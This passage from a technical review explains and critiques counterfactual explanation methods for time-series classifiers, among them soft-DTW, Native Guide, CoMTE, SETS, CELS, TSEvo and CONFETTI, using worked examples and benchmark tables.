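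### Aligning with real neighbours: soft-DTW

*Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (March 2026) uses real series instead of the class average. Its method pulls the counterfactual towards the $k$ series of the target class nearest to the original, and measures the distance with a version of dynamic time warping (DTW).

Ordinary DTW is awkward for gradient descent because it takes the minimum over all alignment paths. Where two paths tie, a tiny change in the series can switch the minimum from one to the other, and the gradient is undefined. Soft-DTW replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation:

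$$\min{}^{\gamma}\{a_1, \dots, a_n\} = -\gamma \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-a_i/\gamma}$$

For two paths with total distances of 1 and 2, this gives about 0.69 at $\gamma = 1$ and almost 1 at $\gamma = 0.1$. Every path now contributes to the gradient, and those with smaller distances contribute most.

The full loss has four terms:

$$L(x') = \frac{\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2}{mt} + \frac{\lVert x' - x \rVert_1}{mt} + \lambda \left[ \max\bigl(0, \tau - f_{y'}(x')\bigr) + \frac{1}{k} \sum_{z \in N_k} \mathrm{DTW}^{\gamma}(x', z) \right]$$

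The first two terms keep the counterfactual close to the original and discourage scattered edits. The third is zero once the probability of the target class reaches a threshold $\tau$. The fourth is the average soft-DTW distance to the neighbours $N_k$. The defaults are $\lambda = 1$, $k = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$, and the search runs for a fixed number of gradient steps without raising $\lambda$.

As written, the loss strongly favours realism because its first two terms are averages over all the feature points, whereas DTW is a sum along a path of at least $t$ cells. On a series of 150 steps, a gap of 0.5 at every step adds 0.75 to the loss if it is between the counterfactual and the original, but can add up to 37.5 if it is between the counterfactual and a neighbour.

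The paper tests the method on six univariate datasets and two multivariate ones (Cricket and Epilepsy). The classifier is a small convolutional network that is at least 96% accurate on every dataset except Earthquakes, where it reaches 78%. The baselines are *Glacier*, which runs a gradient search on the raw series or in a latent space, and *M-CELS* (2024), which learns a mask for blending in the nearest unlike neighbour. Each cell below gives the results for soft-DTW, Glacier and M-CELS, in that order. Glacier handles only univariate series.

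| Dataset | Validity (%) | L2 to the original | DTW to the target class | Judged normal by Isolation Forest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 100 / 36 / 23 | 1.07 / 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.19 / 1.42 / 2.40 | 100 / 99 / 98 |
| TwoLeadECG | 100 / 23 / 97 | 0.21 / 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.02 / 0.06 / 0.30 | 100 / 100 / 88 |
| GunPoint | 97.5 / 0 / 42.5 | 0.49 / 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.16 / 0.44 / 2.32 | 100 / 100 / 92.5 |
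| Earthquakes | 100 / 0 / 17 | 2.44 / 0.66 / 1.17 | 0.78 / 1.91 / 0.29 | 92 / 100 / 100 |
| Coffee | 100 / 45.5 / 100 | 0.49 / 0.80 / 0.18 | 0.06 / 1.02 / 0.42 | 100 / 100 / 64 |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 100 / 2 / 47 | 0.22 / 0.11 / 0.09 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.37 | 100 / 100 / 83 |
| Cricket | 100 / – / 19 | 12.21 / – / 2.64 | 0.81 / – / 65.92 | 97 / – / 89 |
| Epilepsy | 100 / – / 27 | 3.14 / – / 1.62 | 3.45 / – / 19.21 | 100 / – / 100 |

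Soft-DTW's clearest advantage is validity. It flips nearly every prediction, while Glacier flips none on GunPoint or Earthquakes. Its main drawback is that its L1 and L2 distances are larger than both baselines' on every dataset except Coffee, where Glacier's are larger.

The paper describes the method as best on DTW for every dataset, but in its results M-CELS does much better on Earthquakes, with 0.29 against 0.78. Soft-DTW also has the lowest Isolation Forest result on that dataset.

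The baselines' distances are hard to interpret because they include failed attempts. Glacier's L2 of 0.17 on GunPoint comes entirely from series that kept their original class, and a series that has hardly changed will be close to the original and get a normal score from an Isolation Forest. The fairest comparisons are on Coffee and TwoLeadECG, where M-CELS nearly always succeeds. On TwoLeadECG, soft-DTW's changes are 1.8 times as large under L2, but its counterfactuals are much closer to the target class, a trade-off similar to the one on Coffee.

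The tuning also favoured soft-DTW, because the researchers chose $\lambda$ and $k$ by trying several values on three of the eight test datasets (CBF, TwoLeadECG and GunPoint) but ran the baselines at their recommended settings. In that search, raising $k$ from 5 to 20 made the counterfactuals less realistic and less close to the original series, probably because a larger group of neighbours contains more varied shapes and the counterfactual becomes a compromise between them. Using real neighbours therefore reduces the problem with TimeX's class average but doesn't remove it.

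## How do methods build counterfactuals from pieces of real series?

A gradient search invents new values and then needs extra penalties to keep them realistic. Another family of methods takes its values from real recordings. These methods start from the series $x$ and a training series of the target class, usually the nearest unlike neighbour, and copy across enough of the neighbour to change the classifier's output. Most of them extend the simple blend of a series and its neighbour by giving each feature point its own fraction:

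$$x' = (1-\theta) \odot x + \theta \odot x_{\text{NUN}}$$

Here $\theta$ holds the fractions, each between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication. Native Guide sets $\theta$ to 1 inside one window and 0 elsewhere, CoMTE sets it to 1 across whole channels, and CELS learns a separate fraction for every time step. Under L1, L2 or L-infinity, the counterfactual can't be further from $x$ than the neighbour is, because no value moves past the neighbour's.

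### Native Guide

Native Guide, the method of Delaney and colleagues, works on univariate series:

1. Find the nearest unlike neighbour in the training data, using L2 distance.
2. Compute a weight for each time step that measures its influence on the current prediction.
3. Choose a short window length, find the window of that length with the largest total weight, and replace its values with the neighbour's values at the same time steps.
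4. Run the classifier. If the class hasn't changed, lengthen the window and go back to step 3.

The weights come from a class activation map, a kind of saliency map for convolutional networks. In the last convolutional layer, each filter $k$ outputs a value $h_{k,i}$ at each time step $i$, which is high where the series contains the pattern that the filter detects. The network averages each filter's output over the $t$ time steps, then adds up the averages using a weight $w_k$ for the class in question. Swapping the order of the two sums gives

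$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \left( \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} h_{k,i} \right) = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \left( \sum_k w_k h_{k,i} \right)$$

The bracketed term on the right is the map's value at time step $i$, which is how much that step contributes to the class score.

If the window keeps growing, it eventually covers the whole series and $x'$ is simply the neighbour, so the method can't fail as long as the classifier itself gives the neighbour a different class. Kan and colleagues found that it always succeeded on the 20 univariate datasets they tried. But in *Info-CELS*, Li, Bahri and colleagues (2024) reported that Native Guide flipped every prediction on five two-class datasets, but only 56% on CBF, which has three classes, and 14% on Plane, which has seven. They suspected that poor class activation maps were the cause. A poor map should only widen the window, though, so the cause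 is more likely to be in the implementation, such as a limit on the window or neighbours that the classifier mislabels.

Another limitation is that the map shows where the evidence for the current class lies without taking the neighbour into account. If the two series are almost identical in that window, copying the neighbour's values changes very little and the window has to grow.

### A window swap by hand

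Take a six-step series $x = (0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2)$ and a neighbour $(1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3)$. Suppose the classifier outputs Gun if the score $x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 - 9$ is positive and Point otherwise. The original scores −9 and the neighbour scores 2. Suppose also that the map gives the most weight to step 2, followed by step 3.

A window of length 1 replaces only step 2, giving $(0, 2, 0, 1, 2, 2)$. The score is −3, so the class is still Point. A window of length 2 replaces steps 2 and 3, giving $(0, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2)$. The score is now 1, so the class changes to Gun and the search stops. This series has an L1 distance of 4 from the original, compared with 8 for the whole neighbour.

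The swap changes the series more than necessary. Moving those two values 90% of the way to the neighbour's would reach the boundary, and raising the second value alone by just over 3 would be an even smaller change under L1. The swap also makes the new series jump by 2 between steps 1 and 2, although neither of the series it came from moves by more than 1 in a single step.

### How Native Guide performed

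Delaney and colleagues tested Native Guide on five UCR datasets (CBF, Chinatown, Coffee, ECG200 and GunPoint), with a network of three convolutional layers as the classifier. They compared it with the unedited neighbour and with Wachter and colleagues' method. Native Guide's counterfactuals were significantly closer to the original than the neighbour was under L1 and L2 (p < 0.01), but this is almost guaranteed, because Native Guide copies only part of the neighbour. It is more informative that Native Guide made smaller maximum changes (L-infinity) than Wachter's method.

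The table shows the percentage of counterfactuals that each outlier detector flagged, with Wachter's method first and Native Guide second.

| Dataset | Isolation Forest | Local Outlier Factor | SVM, raw values | SVM, matrix profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 15 / 9 | 9 / 0 | 69 / 50 | 61 / 34 |
| Chinatown | 48 / 37 | 11 / 0 | 44 / 7 | 87 / 22 |
| Coffee | 41 / 37 | 4 / 4 | 25 / 14 | 43 / 21 |
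| ECG200 | 28 / 26 | 22 / 2 | 50 / 16 | 44 / 13 |
| GunPoint | 23 / 20 | 19 / 23 | 18 / 11 | 57 / 30 |

Native Guide did better in 18 of the 20 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one. Its advantage varies a lot between detectors, and the percentages are hard to judge in absolute terms without knowing how many real test series the same detectors would flag. The comparison may also be a little unfair to Wachter's method. Delaney and colleagues ran it with Nelder-Mead, an optimiser that doesn't use gradients and tends to perform poorly with a hundred or more variables, so the optimiser may have caused some of the method's erratic spikes.

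In the coffee example that Delaney and colleagues plotted, the single window fell on a part of the spectrum that carries information about caffeine. Arabica beans contain less caffeine than Robusta beans, so the window showed that the classifier was using a real chemical difference.

On the GunPoint series that Kan and colleagues examined, Native Guide replaced the entire peak. The result was smooth and plausible, but much further from the original than the two-point zigzag from Wachter's method. They counted two changed segments, although Native Guide had copied a single block, because the original and copied values nearly coincided for a stretch in the middle of the block.

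### CoMTE: swapping whole channels

CoMTE, the channel-swapping method of Ates and colleagues, works on multivariate series. It takes a real series $x_{\text{dist}}$ of the target class, which they call a distractor, and builds

$$x' = (I - A)\,x + A\,x_{\text{dist}}$$

$I$ is the identity matrix and $A$ is a diagonal matrix with one entry per channel, which is 1 if the channel comes from the distractor and 0 if it comes from the original. With two channels and $A = \mathrm{diag}(0, 1)$, $x'$ has the original's first channel and the distractor's second.

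The initial version of the loss was $(1 - f_c(x'))^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$, where $f_c$ is the probability of the target class $c$ and $\lVert A \rVert_1$ is the number of swapped channels. Pushing the probability all the way to 1 was usually infeasible and barely changed the explanation, so Ates and colleagues relaxed it to

$$L = \bigl(\max(0,\ 0.95 - f_c(x'))\bigr)^2 + \lambda \max(0,\ \lVert A \rVert_1 - 3)$$

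Raising the probability above 0.95 no longer lowers the loss, and swapping up to three channels adds no penalty. The limit is three because research on how people explain things suggests that three features suit an explanation. Suppose swapping two channels gives a probability of 0.90 and swapping five gives 0.97. The losses are 0.0025 and $2\lambda$, so the two-channel swap has the lower loss when $\lambda$ is above 0.00125. But a one-channel swap and a three-channel swap that both reach 0.95 have the same loss of zero, so the formula doesn't favour the simpler one. The target of 0.95 also pushes the result well past the decision boundary.

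CoMTE uses the nearest correctly labelled series of the target class as distractors, and the user sets how many to try. It searches for a good $A$ for each distractor, then returns the result with the lowest loss. It never mixes channels from several distractors, because that would remove the guarantee of a solution.

Choosing the best set of channels is NP-hard, so CoMTE uses two approximate searches. The greedy search tries swapping each channel in turn, keeps the swap that raises the target probability most, and repeats until the probability reaches 0.95. Finding three swaps takes 24 + 23 + 22 = 69 trials on NATOPS and 2,514 on a supercomputer dataset with 839 channels. The search needs a distractor whose own target probability reaches 0.95, which is stricter than requiring it to belong to the target class. It can also choose poor swaps when two channels have an effect only in combination,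 because it tests one swap at a time.

Random-restart hill climbing is faster than the greedy search. It starts from a random $A$, tries small random changes, and keeps any that don't increase the loss. After too many failed attempts, it restarts from another random $A$ in case it was stuck in a local minimum. CoMTE then removes any swapped channel that has no effect on the target probability. If no swapped channels are left, it falls back on the greedy search.

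Ates and colleagues tested CoMTE on NATOPS and three sets of supercomputer monitoring data with 563 to 839 channels. Most explanations used fewer than three channels, though some hard cases needed up to ten. To check that the chosen channels mattered, they trained logistic regression models that each used fewer than ten channels. CoMTE never selected a channel that the model ignored, which is expected because swapping an ignored channel can't change the output. They also took the swaps that corrected one misclassified series and applied them to others with the same error. The swaps corrected over 40% of these on average, so a few explanations may be enough to diagnose a common fault.

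Combining channels from different real recordings can produce an unrealistic series. In NATOPS, replacing the hand's coordinates with those from another recording while leaving the wrist's unchanged could separate the hand from the arm. Using real series guarantees feasibility only for each channel separately, although Ates and colleagues argue that it guarantees a feasible explanation. Schlegel and Seidl point out that physical systems often require coordinated changes across channels, which most current methods don't guarantee.

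### Swapping characteristic patterns

Native Guide depends on a saliency map to choose the window. An alternative is to search the training data in advance for stretches that are typical of each class.

**Shapelets.** SETS, which Bahri, Filali Boubrahimi and Hamdi (2022), in *Shapelet-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Multivariate Time Series*, introduced, begins by extracting many short stretches from the training series. It slides each stretch $S$ along every series $T$ and records the distance to the best match:

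$$\mathrm{sDist}(S, T) = \min_{w \subset T} d(S, w)$$

where $w$ runs over the stretches of $T$ that are as long as $S$. A good shapelet has small distances to the series of one class and large distances to the rest. SETS scores this by information gain, a measure of how cleanly the best cut-off on the distance separates the classes. It then discards any shapelet that occurs in more than one class.

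SETS changes a series one channel at a time, starting with the channel whose shapelets scored highest. It replaces each shapelet of the current class with values from the series' nearest neighbour in the target class, and inserts shapelets of the target class at the times where they usually occur. After each change it checks the classifier's prediction. If changing any single channel is not enough to reach the target class, it tries combinations of channels.

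Bahri and colleagues tested SETS on solar-flare prediction, using 12-hour recordings of the sun's magnetic field in four classes. After four hours of mining for shapelets, they produced 1,221 counterfactuals. SETS changed 2.6 channels on average, and its median L1 distance was 86, compared with 837 for Native Guide and 2,148 for CoMTE. The Native Guide figure is weak evidence of how the window method performs, because the researchers joined all the channels into one long series and used a version of Native Guide that alters every time step. CoMTE's distance results largely from replacing whole channels.

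SG-CF (2022) uses a gradient search to minimise Wachter's loss plus a penalty on the distance between the counterfactual and a prominent shapelet from the training set. The optimiser can then adapt the shape to its surroundings instead of pasting it in. Li and colleagues tested SG-CF for *Info-CELS* and found that it flipped between 61% and 100% of predictions, depending on the dataset. They thought the variation might come from the quality of the shapelet.

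**Motifs.** *Motif-guided Time Series Counterfactual Explanations* (Li, Filali Boubrahimi and Hamdi, 2022) uses "motif" to mean the stretch that best represents a class, rather than the usual recurring pattern. Its method, MG-CF, finds this stretch much as one would find a shapelet, considering stretches of 30%, 50% and 70% of the series length. Each GunPoint series has 106, 76 and 46 stretches of these lengths, so the 50 training series give 11,400 candidates. MG-CF keeps the best one for each class and pastes it, at its original position, into every series that needs to change to that class.

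The method is very fast because it does no searching once it has the motifs. On five two-class datasets, it changed fewer separate segments than Native Guide and a gradient method. But the algorithm never checks whether the class has flipped, and it can't make an edit shorter than 30% of the series, even if changing five time steps would be enough.

A **discord** is a stretch of a series that has no close match elsewhere. DiscoX (2024) replaces discords that disproportionately influence the classifier, according to Schlegel and Seidl. The method seems best suited to problems where a local anomaly, such as an irregular heartbeat, defines one class.

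### CELS and Info-CELS: learning what to blend

CELS (2023) makes the choice of time steps part of the optimisation. It starts with a random mask $\theta$, blends the series with its neighbour using the formula at the start of this section, and adjusts the mask by gradient descent on

$$L = \lambda\,\bigl(1 - f_{y'}(x')\bigr) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \theta_i + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} (\theta_i - \theta_{i+1})^2$$

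The first term raises the probability of the target class $y'$, the second keeps the mask small, and the third discourages sudden changes between adjacent time steps. Unlike a class activation map, the mask depends on the neighbour. Where the two series have the same value, the mask weight has no effect on the prediction, so the second term drives it towards zero. *M-CELS* extends this method to multivariate series.

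After training, CELS rounds the mask, setting weights above a cut-off to 1 and the rest to 0. This was meant to make the edits sparser, but it can undo the counterfactual. In the six-step example, suppose the learned mask is $(0.4, 1, 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0)$. The blend is $(0.4, 2, 1.4, 1.3, 2, 2)$, which scores 0.2 and is classified as Gun. With a cut-off of 0.8, only step 2 gets a weight of 1. The series becomes $(0, 2, 0, 1, 2, 2)$, which has a sharp spike and scores −3, so it is classified as Point again.

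Info-CELS simply leaves out the rounding. Li and colleagues compared the two versions on seven UCR datasets:

| Dataset | Predictions flipped by CELS (%) | Predictions flipped by Info-CELS (%) | Target probability, CELS | Target probability, Info-CELS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 79 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| GunPoint | 68 | 100 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| ECG200 | 82 | 100 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TwoLeadECG | 60 | 100 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
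| CBF | 71 | 100 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| BirdChicken | 50 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Plane | 57 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.81 |

Info-CELS also produces more plausible counterfactuals than CELS. On GunPoint, an Isolation Forest flagged 18% of them as outliers, down from 21% with CELS, and on Plane, a One-Class SVM flagged 2%, down from 35%. However, Info-CELS changes more time steps.

The high target probabilities suggest that many of these edits are larger than necessary. On Coffee, Info-CELS already flipped every prediction at $\lambda = 0.3$, and the L1 distance rose steadily as $\lambda$ increased, but the main experiments used $\lambda = 1$.

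The 100% success rate is an experimental result, not a guarantee. At $\lambda = 1$, the loss is at most 1 if the series is left unchanged and at least 1 if the whole neighbour is copied, because every $\theta_i$ is then 1. Complete replacement, which Native Guide can fall back on, therefore never has a lower loss than making no change. If a prediction flips only when nearly all of the neighbour is present, the optimiser may leave the series unchanged.

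### Jumps at the seams

A pasted segment rarely matches the values next to it at both ends. UCR series have the same mean and standard deviation, but two of them can still differ at any given time step.

SETS tries to reduce the mismatch by rescaling each inserted piece to the range of the original channel. This can increase the mismatch instead, because a shallow dip becomes a deep one if the method stretches it across a much larger range. On GunPoint, Kan and colleagues saw SETS insert a ditch-shaped shapelet whose minimum and maximum didn't match those of the segment it replaced. The counterfactual had a gap near step 135 of a size that never occurs in the training series.

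The graded mask of Info-CELS is a better remedy, because the series can move gradually from its own values to the neighbour's. However, the smoothness term applies to the mask, not the series, so even a small difference between adjacent weights can produce a visible jump where the neighbour's value is far from the original.

### Neighbours that are out of step

All the methods that copy values at matching time steps assume that the same events happen at the same times in both series. Suppose $x = (0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ has one peak and its neighbour $(0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0)$ has the same peak three steps later. Copying the neighbour's last three steps into $x$ gives $(0, 2, 0, 0, 2, 0)$, which has two peaks, though each original series has only one. In a heartbeat recording, this would add a beat.

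Delaney and colleagues offer an alternative that aligns the series first, using the same dynamic time warping average that TimeX applies to a whole class. It averages only $x$ and its neighbour, giving the neighbour more weight until the class flips. The drawback is that the edit spreads over the whole series instead of one window. In the solar-flare test, 11 of Native Guide's 1,221 counterfactuals were also so far from the data that they raised the mean L1 distance above $10^{12}$. Bahri and colleagues attributed this to the method increasing the weight until a counterfactual appears. An average can't lie outside the range of the series it combines, so the weight had presumably exceeded 100%.

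SETS places each shapelet at the average of the positions where it occurs in the training data. This works if the shapelet occurs at about the same time in each series. If it occurs early in some series and late in others, the average falls in the middle, where it may never occur.

### When there is no usable pattern

Shapelet methods fail if the classes have no distinctive stretches of series. On the UCR dataset Computers, Kan and colleagues found that after SETS discarded the shapelets shared between classes, some classes had none left, and every attempt to reach those classes failed. They suggest storing more shapelets per class and loosening the threshold for a match, which they thought was too strict on many datasets.

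Building counterfactuals this way gets harder with more channels. SETS divides its mining time among the channels, so it searches each one less thoroughly, and the number of possible channel combinations doubles with each channel added. The NATOPS dataset has nearly 17 million combinations, and SETS ran out of time on it.

CELS needs no shapelets, and Native Guide needs only a saliency map. One such map, the class activation map, requires a suitable convolutional network, so Kan and colleagues had to leave Native Guide out of their tests on a plain multilayer network. Delaney and colleagues suggest SHAP as a substitute, since it can estimate each input's influence by querying the classifier. But if the classes differ throughout the series, as in FordA, replacing a short stretch will not change the predicted class, however the saliency weights are computed.

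### Dependence on the training set

A method that copies real series can only propose patterns that appear in the recorded data. In small datasets such as Coffee, with 28 training series, and TwoLeadECG, with 23, the nearest neighbour may be quite unlike the series being explained. Schlegel and Seidl warn that these methods favour common patterns and may overlook rare but valid alternatives. For example, if every Gun series in the training set came from one actor, every counterfactual built from them would contain that actor's way of reaching for the holster.

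Trying more neighbours helps when the training set is varied enough. CoMTE compares several distractors and keeps the best result, while Native Guide can be rerun with the next nearest neighbour to give a second explanation. Both methods need training data, which a hospital, for instance, may be unable to share. CFWoT (2024) edits stretches of a series without using training data, so it can't copy from real recordings.

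## How do evolutionary methods balance several aims at once?

Copying values from a real neighbour still requires deciding how much to copy and where, and a change that is better on one measure is often worse on another. Gradient methods set the balance between aims in advance by giving each one a fixed weight in the loss. Evolutionary methods can postpone that choice by improving a population of altered series over many generations and returning several candidates that balance the aims differently. They need only the classifier's outputs, so they also work on decision forests. They can also minimise quantities that have no useful gradient, such as the number of changed steps.

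### The Pareto front

Suppose a search has found four series that all flip a GunPoint prediction from Point to Gun, with these made-up scores:

| Candidate | L2 distance | Changed steps |
|---|---|---|
| A, a tall spike | 3.0 | 2 |
| B, a short bump | 2.6 | 12 |
| C, a long, faint change | 1.0 | 40 |
| D, a long, stronger change | 1.8 | 45 |

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. C dominates D because it is closer to the original and changes fewer steps, so the search can discard D. No candidate dominates A, B or C, so these three form the Pareto front. Moving from one of them to another improves one score and worsens the other.

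A weighted sum would return only one of the three counterfactuals. Suppose the score to minimise is the distance plus $w$ times the number of changed steps. B scores better than A only if $w$ is below 0.04, and better than C only if $w$ is above 0.057, so no weight selects B. Yet B, a 12-step bump, is probably the most recognisable of the three as a hand reaching for a holster.

### How a population evolves

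Most of the methods below use NSGA-II, a general-purpose algorithm from 2002 for problems with several aims. Each generation goes as follows:

1. Choose parents from the current population, favouring those with the best ranks.
2. Exchange parts of the parents to make new candidates (crossover).
3. Change some of the new candidates at random (mutation).
4. Run the classifier on the new candidates and score them on every aim.
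5. Rank old and new candidates together. The Pareto front gets rank 1, the front of what remains gets rank 2, and so on. Fill the next population from the top. If only part of a rank fits, keep the candidates whose scores are least like the others'.

Crossover can combine two edits that are each too weak to change the class. In the six-step example from the previous section, copying only step 2 from the neighbour gives a score of −3, and copying only step 3 gives −5, so the classifier still labels both series Point. If crossover takes the first two steps from the first series and the rest from the second, the new series has both edits. Its score is 1, so the classifier labels it Gun.

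### TSEvo

Schlegel and Seidl list MOC (2020), a general multi-objective search, as the earliest member of this family. In 2022, Höllig, Kulbach and Thoma introduced TSEvo, which adapted the approach to univariate and multivariate time series. According to the *TSEvo* documentation page from FZI Forschungszentrum Informatik, a German research institute, its three objectives are proximity, sparsity and output distance, which measures how far the classifier's output is from the target class. None of them measures plausibility, so any realism has to come from the mutations.

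The code in tscf-eval's *Source code for tscf_eval.counterfactuals.tsevo*, a 2026 reimplementation, shows the details. The population starts as 52 identical copies of the original series. Each copy gets a window size of 5, 10 or 20 time steps. Crossover cuts two series into windows and exchanges each pair of matching windows with a probability of one half. There are three kinds of mutation:

- **Values from the other class.** TSEvo replaces one window with the values at the same time steps in a random series that the classifier puts in the target class.
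- **Frequency changes.** It splits the series into frequency bands with a Fourier transform and replaces a band with one from a target-class series. *ConceptCF* gives the widths of the bands as 1, 4, 9 and so on, so slow oscillations get narrower bands than fast ones.
- **Gaussian noise.** It perturbs the values at random, using statistics from the target-class series.

The window mutation creates seams, as do the methods in the previous section. Replacing a frequency band avoids seams and suits data such as FordA, where the classes differ in frequency, but it changes nearly every time step, so it scores badly on sparsity. Noise doesn't look like any real recording.

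The output distance is $1 - p$ while the series keeps its original class, where $p$ is the probability of the target class. Once the class changes, the distance is the larger of $0.5 - p$ and zero. Raising $p$ above one half therefore doesn't reduce the distance further, which suits the aim of finding a series just across the decision boundary.

Validity is only one of the three aims, so an unedited copy of the original series stays on the Pareto front even though it explains nothing. Its distance is zero and it has no changed steps, so no other candidate can dominate it. The reimplementation therefore returns the valid candidate with the smallest L1 distance or, if there is none, the candidate closest to flipping the classifier's prediction.

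### Sub-SpaCE and Multi-SpaCE

Refoyo and Luengo evolve a mask instead of the values. Each entry in the mask determines whether a time step keeps its original value or takes the value of the nearest unlike neighbour. A random mask would be a poor start, since for a series of 150 steps it contains about 38 separate segments on average. Sub-SpaCE (2023), their method for univariate series, creates and mutates masks with custom rules that favour a few contiguous segments.

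Sub-SpaCE combines its aims in one weighted score, with a large penalty for failing to change the class. Multi-SpaCE extends the method to multivariate series and replaces the single score with a Pareto front over proximity, sparsity, plausibility and contiguity. Refoyo and Luengo require every counterfactual to change the class, which excludes the unedited original.

*ConceptCF* (July 2026) returns to a weighted score but evolves properties of the whole series, such as its trend, scale or low-frequency component. An explanation can take the form "the output would be Sit instead of Walk if the movement were larger". The method mutates numbers such as the scale by adding noise, and replaces components such as the low-frequency curve with similar ones from the training data. The starting population includes the unedited neighbour, and the best candidate always survives, so the final counterfactual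 can't score worse than the neighbour. This also guarantees validity, as long as the classifier itself gives the neighbour a different class.

### TX-Gen

*TX-Gen* (Huang, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2024) represents each candidate as three whole numbers: the start of a segment, its end, and the index of one of four reference series used as a guide. Sub-SpaCE and Native Guide use saliency maps to choose where to start, but Huang and colleagues thought this might bias the search, so they start from random segments.

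They choose the references by the classifier's output instead of by shape. The distance between series $x$ and $z$ is

$$D_f(x, z) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(f(x) \,\|\, p) + \mathrm{KL}(f(z) \,\|\, p)}{2}}$$

where $p$ is the average of the two lists of class probabilities and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one list differs from another. The references are the four series with the smallest distance among those in a different predicted class. With two classes, these are the series of the other class that the classifier is least sure about, and they may look nothing like the original.

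TX-Gen fills in a segment by fitting an autoregressive model, which predicts each value from the ones before it, to the difference between the reference and the original. It then adds the predicted differences to the original, which smooths out noise in the reference. The search has two objectives. One is the distance $D_f$ from the candidate to the nearest reference, with a penalty value of 1.01 if the class hasn't changed. The other is the average of the share of changed steps and a normalised L2 distance.

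On seven UCR datasets and two classifiers, TX-Gen flipped every prediction while changing between 2% and 12% of the time steps on average. TSEvo flipped between 7% and 56% of them. TX-Gen accepts a change to any other class, which is easier than reaching a chosen one when there are many classes. Its counterfactuals always have one changed segment because the three-number format allows only one, while TSEvo's have 13.8 on average. If a prediction flips only when two distant parts of the series change, a single segment has to cover both parts and everything between them. Huang and colleagues suggest that users could combine segments from several counterfactuals.

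### CONFETTI

CONFETTI, from Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual eXplainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification*, uses a saliency map to narrow the search before evolution begins. It appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026 and works in four stages:

1. **Neighbour.** Find the nearest series that the classifier puts in a different class with a probability of at least $\theta$, a threshold that the user sets. If there is none, stop without an answer.
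2. **Window.** Compute the neighbour's class activation map and find the two-step window with the most weight. Copy the neighbour's values there in every channel, and lengthen the window until the target probability reaches $\theta$.
3. **Evolution.** Search for smaller edits in a window about half as long. If this succeeds, try a shorter window, and if it fails, a longer one.
4. **Choice.** Return all the counterfactuals found, and mark one as best using a weight $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ only sparsity counts, and at $\alpha = 1$ only the target probability.

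Native Guide looks for the stretch that supports the original's current class, whereas CONFETTI looks for the stretch of the neighbour that supports the target class. In the evolution stage, each candidate is a set of switches, one per feature point in the window, and each switch selects either the original's value or the neighbour's. For NATOPS, a window of eight steps has 192 switches and more than $10^{57}$ possible settings. The stage uses NSGA-III, a relative of NSGA-II that keeps the front varied with evenly spaced reference points. It maximises the target probability, minimises both the number of changed feature points and the distance to the original, and accepts only candidates whose target probability is at least $\theta$.

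None of these objectives rewards contiguous edits, so CONFETTI can switch scattered points within its window. This could leave jumps in the series, which Multi-SpaCE's contiguity objective discourages.

Paredes Cetina and colleagues tested CONFETTI on seven UEA datasets of human movement recordings, using two convolutional networks, FCN and ResNet. They compared it with CoMTE, SETS and TSEvo, but not with Multi-SpaCE, which is probably its closest competitor. The table compares CONFETTI with CoMTE, the strongest baseline overall. "Confidence" is 1 minus the probability of the original class, and "unchanged" is the share of feature points that keep their values. The confidence results use $\theta = 0.95$ and the unchanged results $\theta = 0.51$, both with $\alpha = 0.5$.

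| Dataset | Channels × steps | Classes | Confidence, CoMTE / CONFETTI | Unchanged (%), CoMTE / CONFETTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArticularyWordRecognition | 9 × 144 | 25 | 0.95 / 0.98 | 73 / 91 |
| BasicMotions | 6 × 100 | 4 | 0.92 / 0.97 | 49 / 80 |
| Epilepsy | 3 × 207 | 4 | 0.84 / 0.97 | 46 / 80 |
| ERing | 4 × 65 | 6 | 0.70 / 0.98 | 68 / 88 |
| Libras | 2 × 45 | 15 | 0.95 / 0.97 | 25 / 79 |
| NATOPS | 24 × 51 | 6 | 0.76 / 0.98 | 72 / 86 |
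| RacketSports | 6 × 30 | 4 | 0.93 / 0.98 | 56 / 91 |

The abstract reports at least 10% higher confidence and an improvement in sparsity of at least 40%. The paper doesn't define the comparison, but the percentages fit relative gains over CoMTE, averaged across the seven datasets, at $\theta = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.5$:

| Classifier and measure | CoMTE | CONFETTI, $\theta = 0.95$ | Relative gain | CONFETTI, $\theta = 0.51$ |
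|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, confidence | 0.86 | 0.97 | 13% | 0.69 |
| ResNet, confidence | 0.87 | 0.98 | 13% | 0.71 |
| FCN, share unchanged | 0.54 | 0.81 | 50% | 0.85 |
| ResNet, share unchanged | 0.57 | 0.82 | 44% | 0.85 |

On average, confidence rises by 11 percentage points and the unchanged share by 25 to 27, but on four of the seven datasets the gain in confidence over CoMTE is below 10%.

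The sparsity result is more impressive than the confidence result, which follows largely from the setting, because a target probability of at least 0.95 leaves at most 0.05 for the original class. CoMTE's average also includes the 7% to 9% of its attempts that failed to change the class. At $\theta = 0.51$, CONFETTI's confidence is well below CoMTE's, as expected for a counterfactual near the decision boundary. Raising $\theta$ to 0.95 increases the average L1 distance on FCN from 112 to 146, so the extra confidence requires a larger change.

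The comparison with TSEvo is harder to trust. TSEvo is supposed to minimise changes, but it changed 99% of feature points, whereas Huang and colleagues had found that it changed between 13% and 70% of each series on average. Paredes Cetina and colleagues stopped it after 100 generations, while FZI Forschungszentrum Informatik sets a default of 500. But if TSEvo starts from copies of the original, stopping early should leave more of the series unchanged, so the limit probably doesn't fully explain the result.

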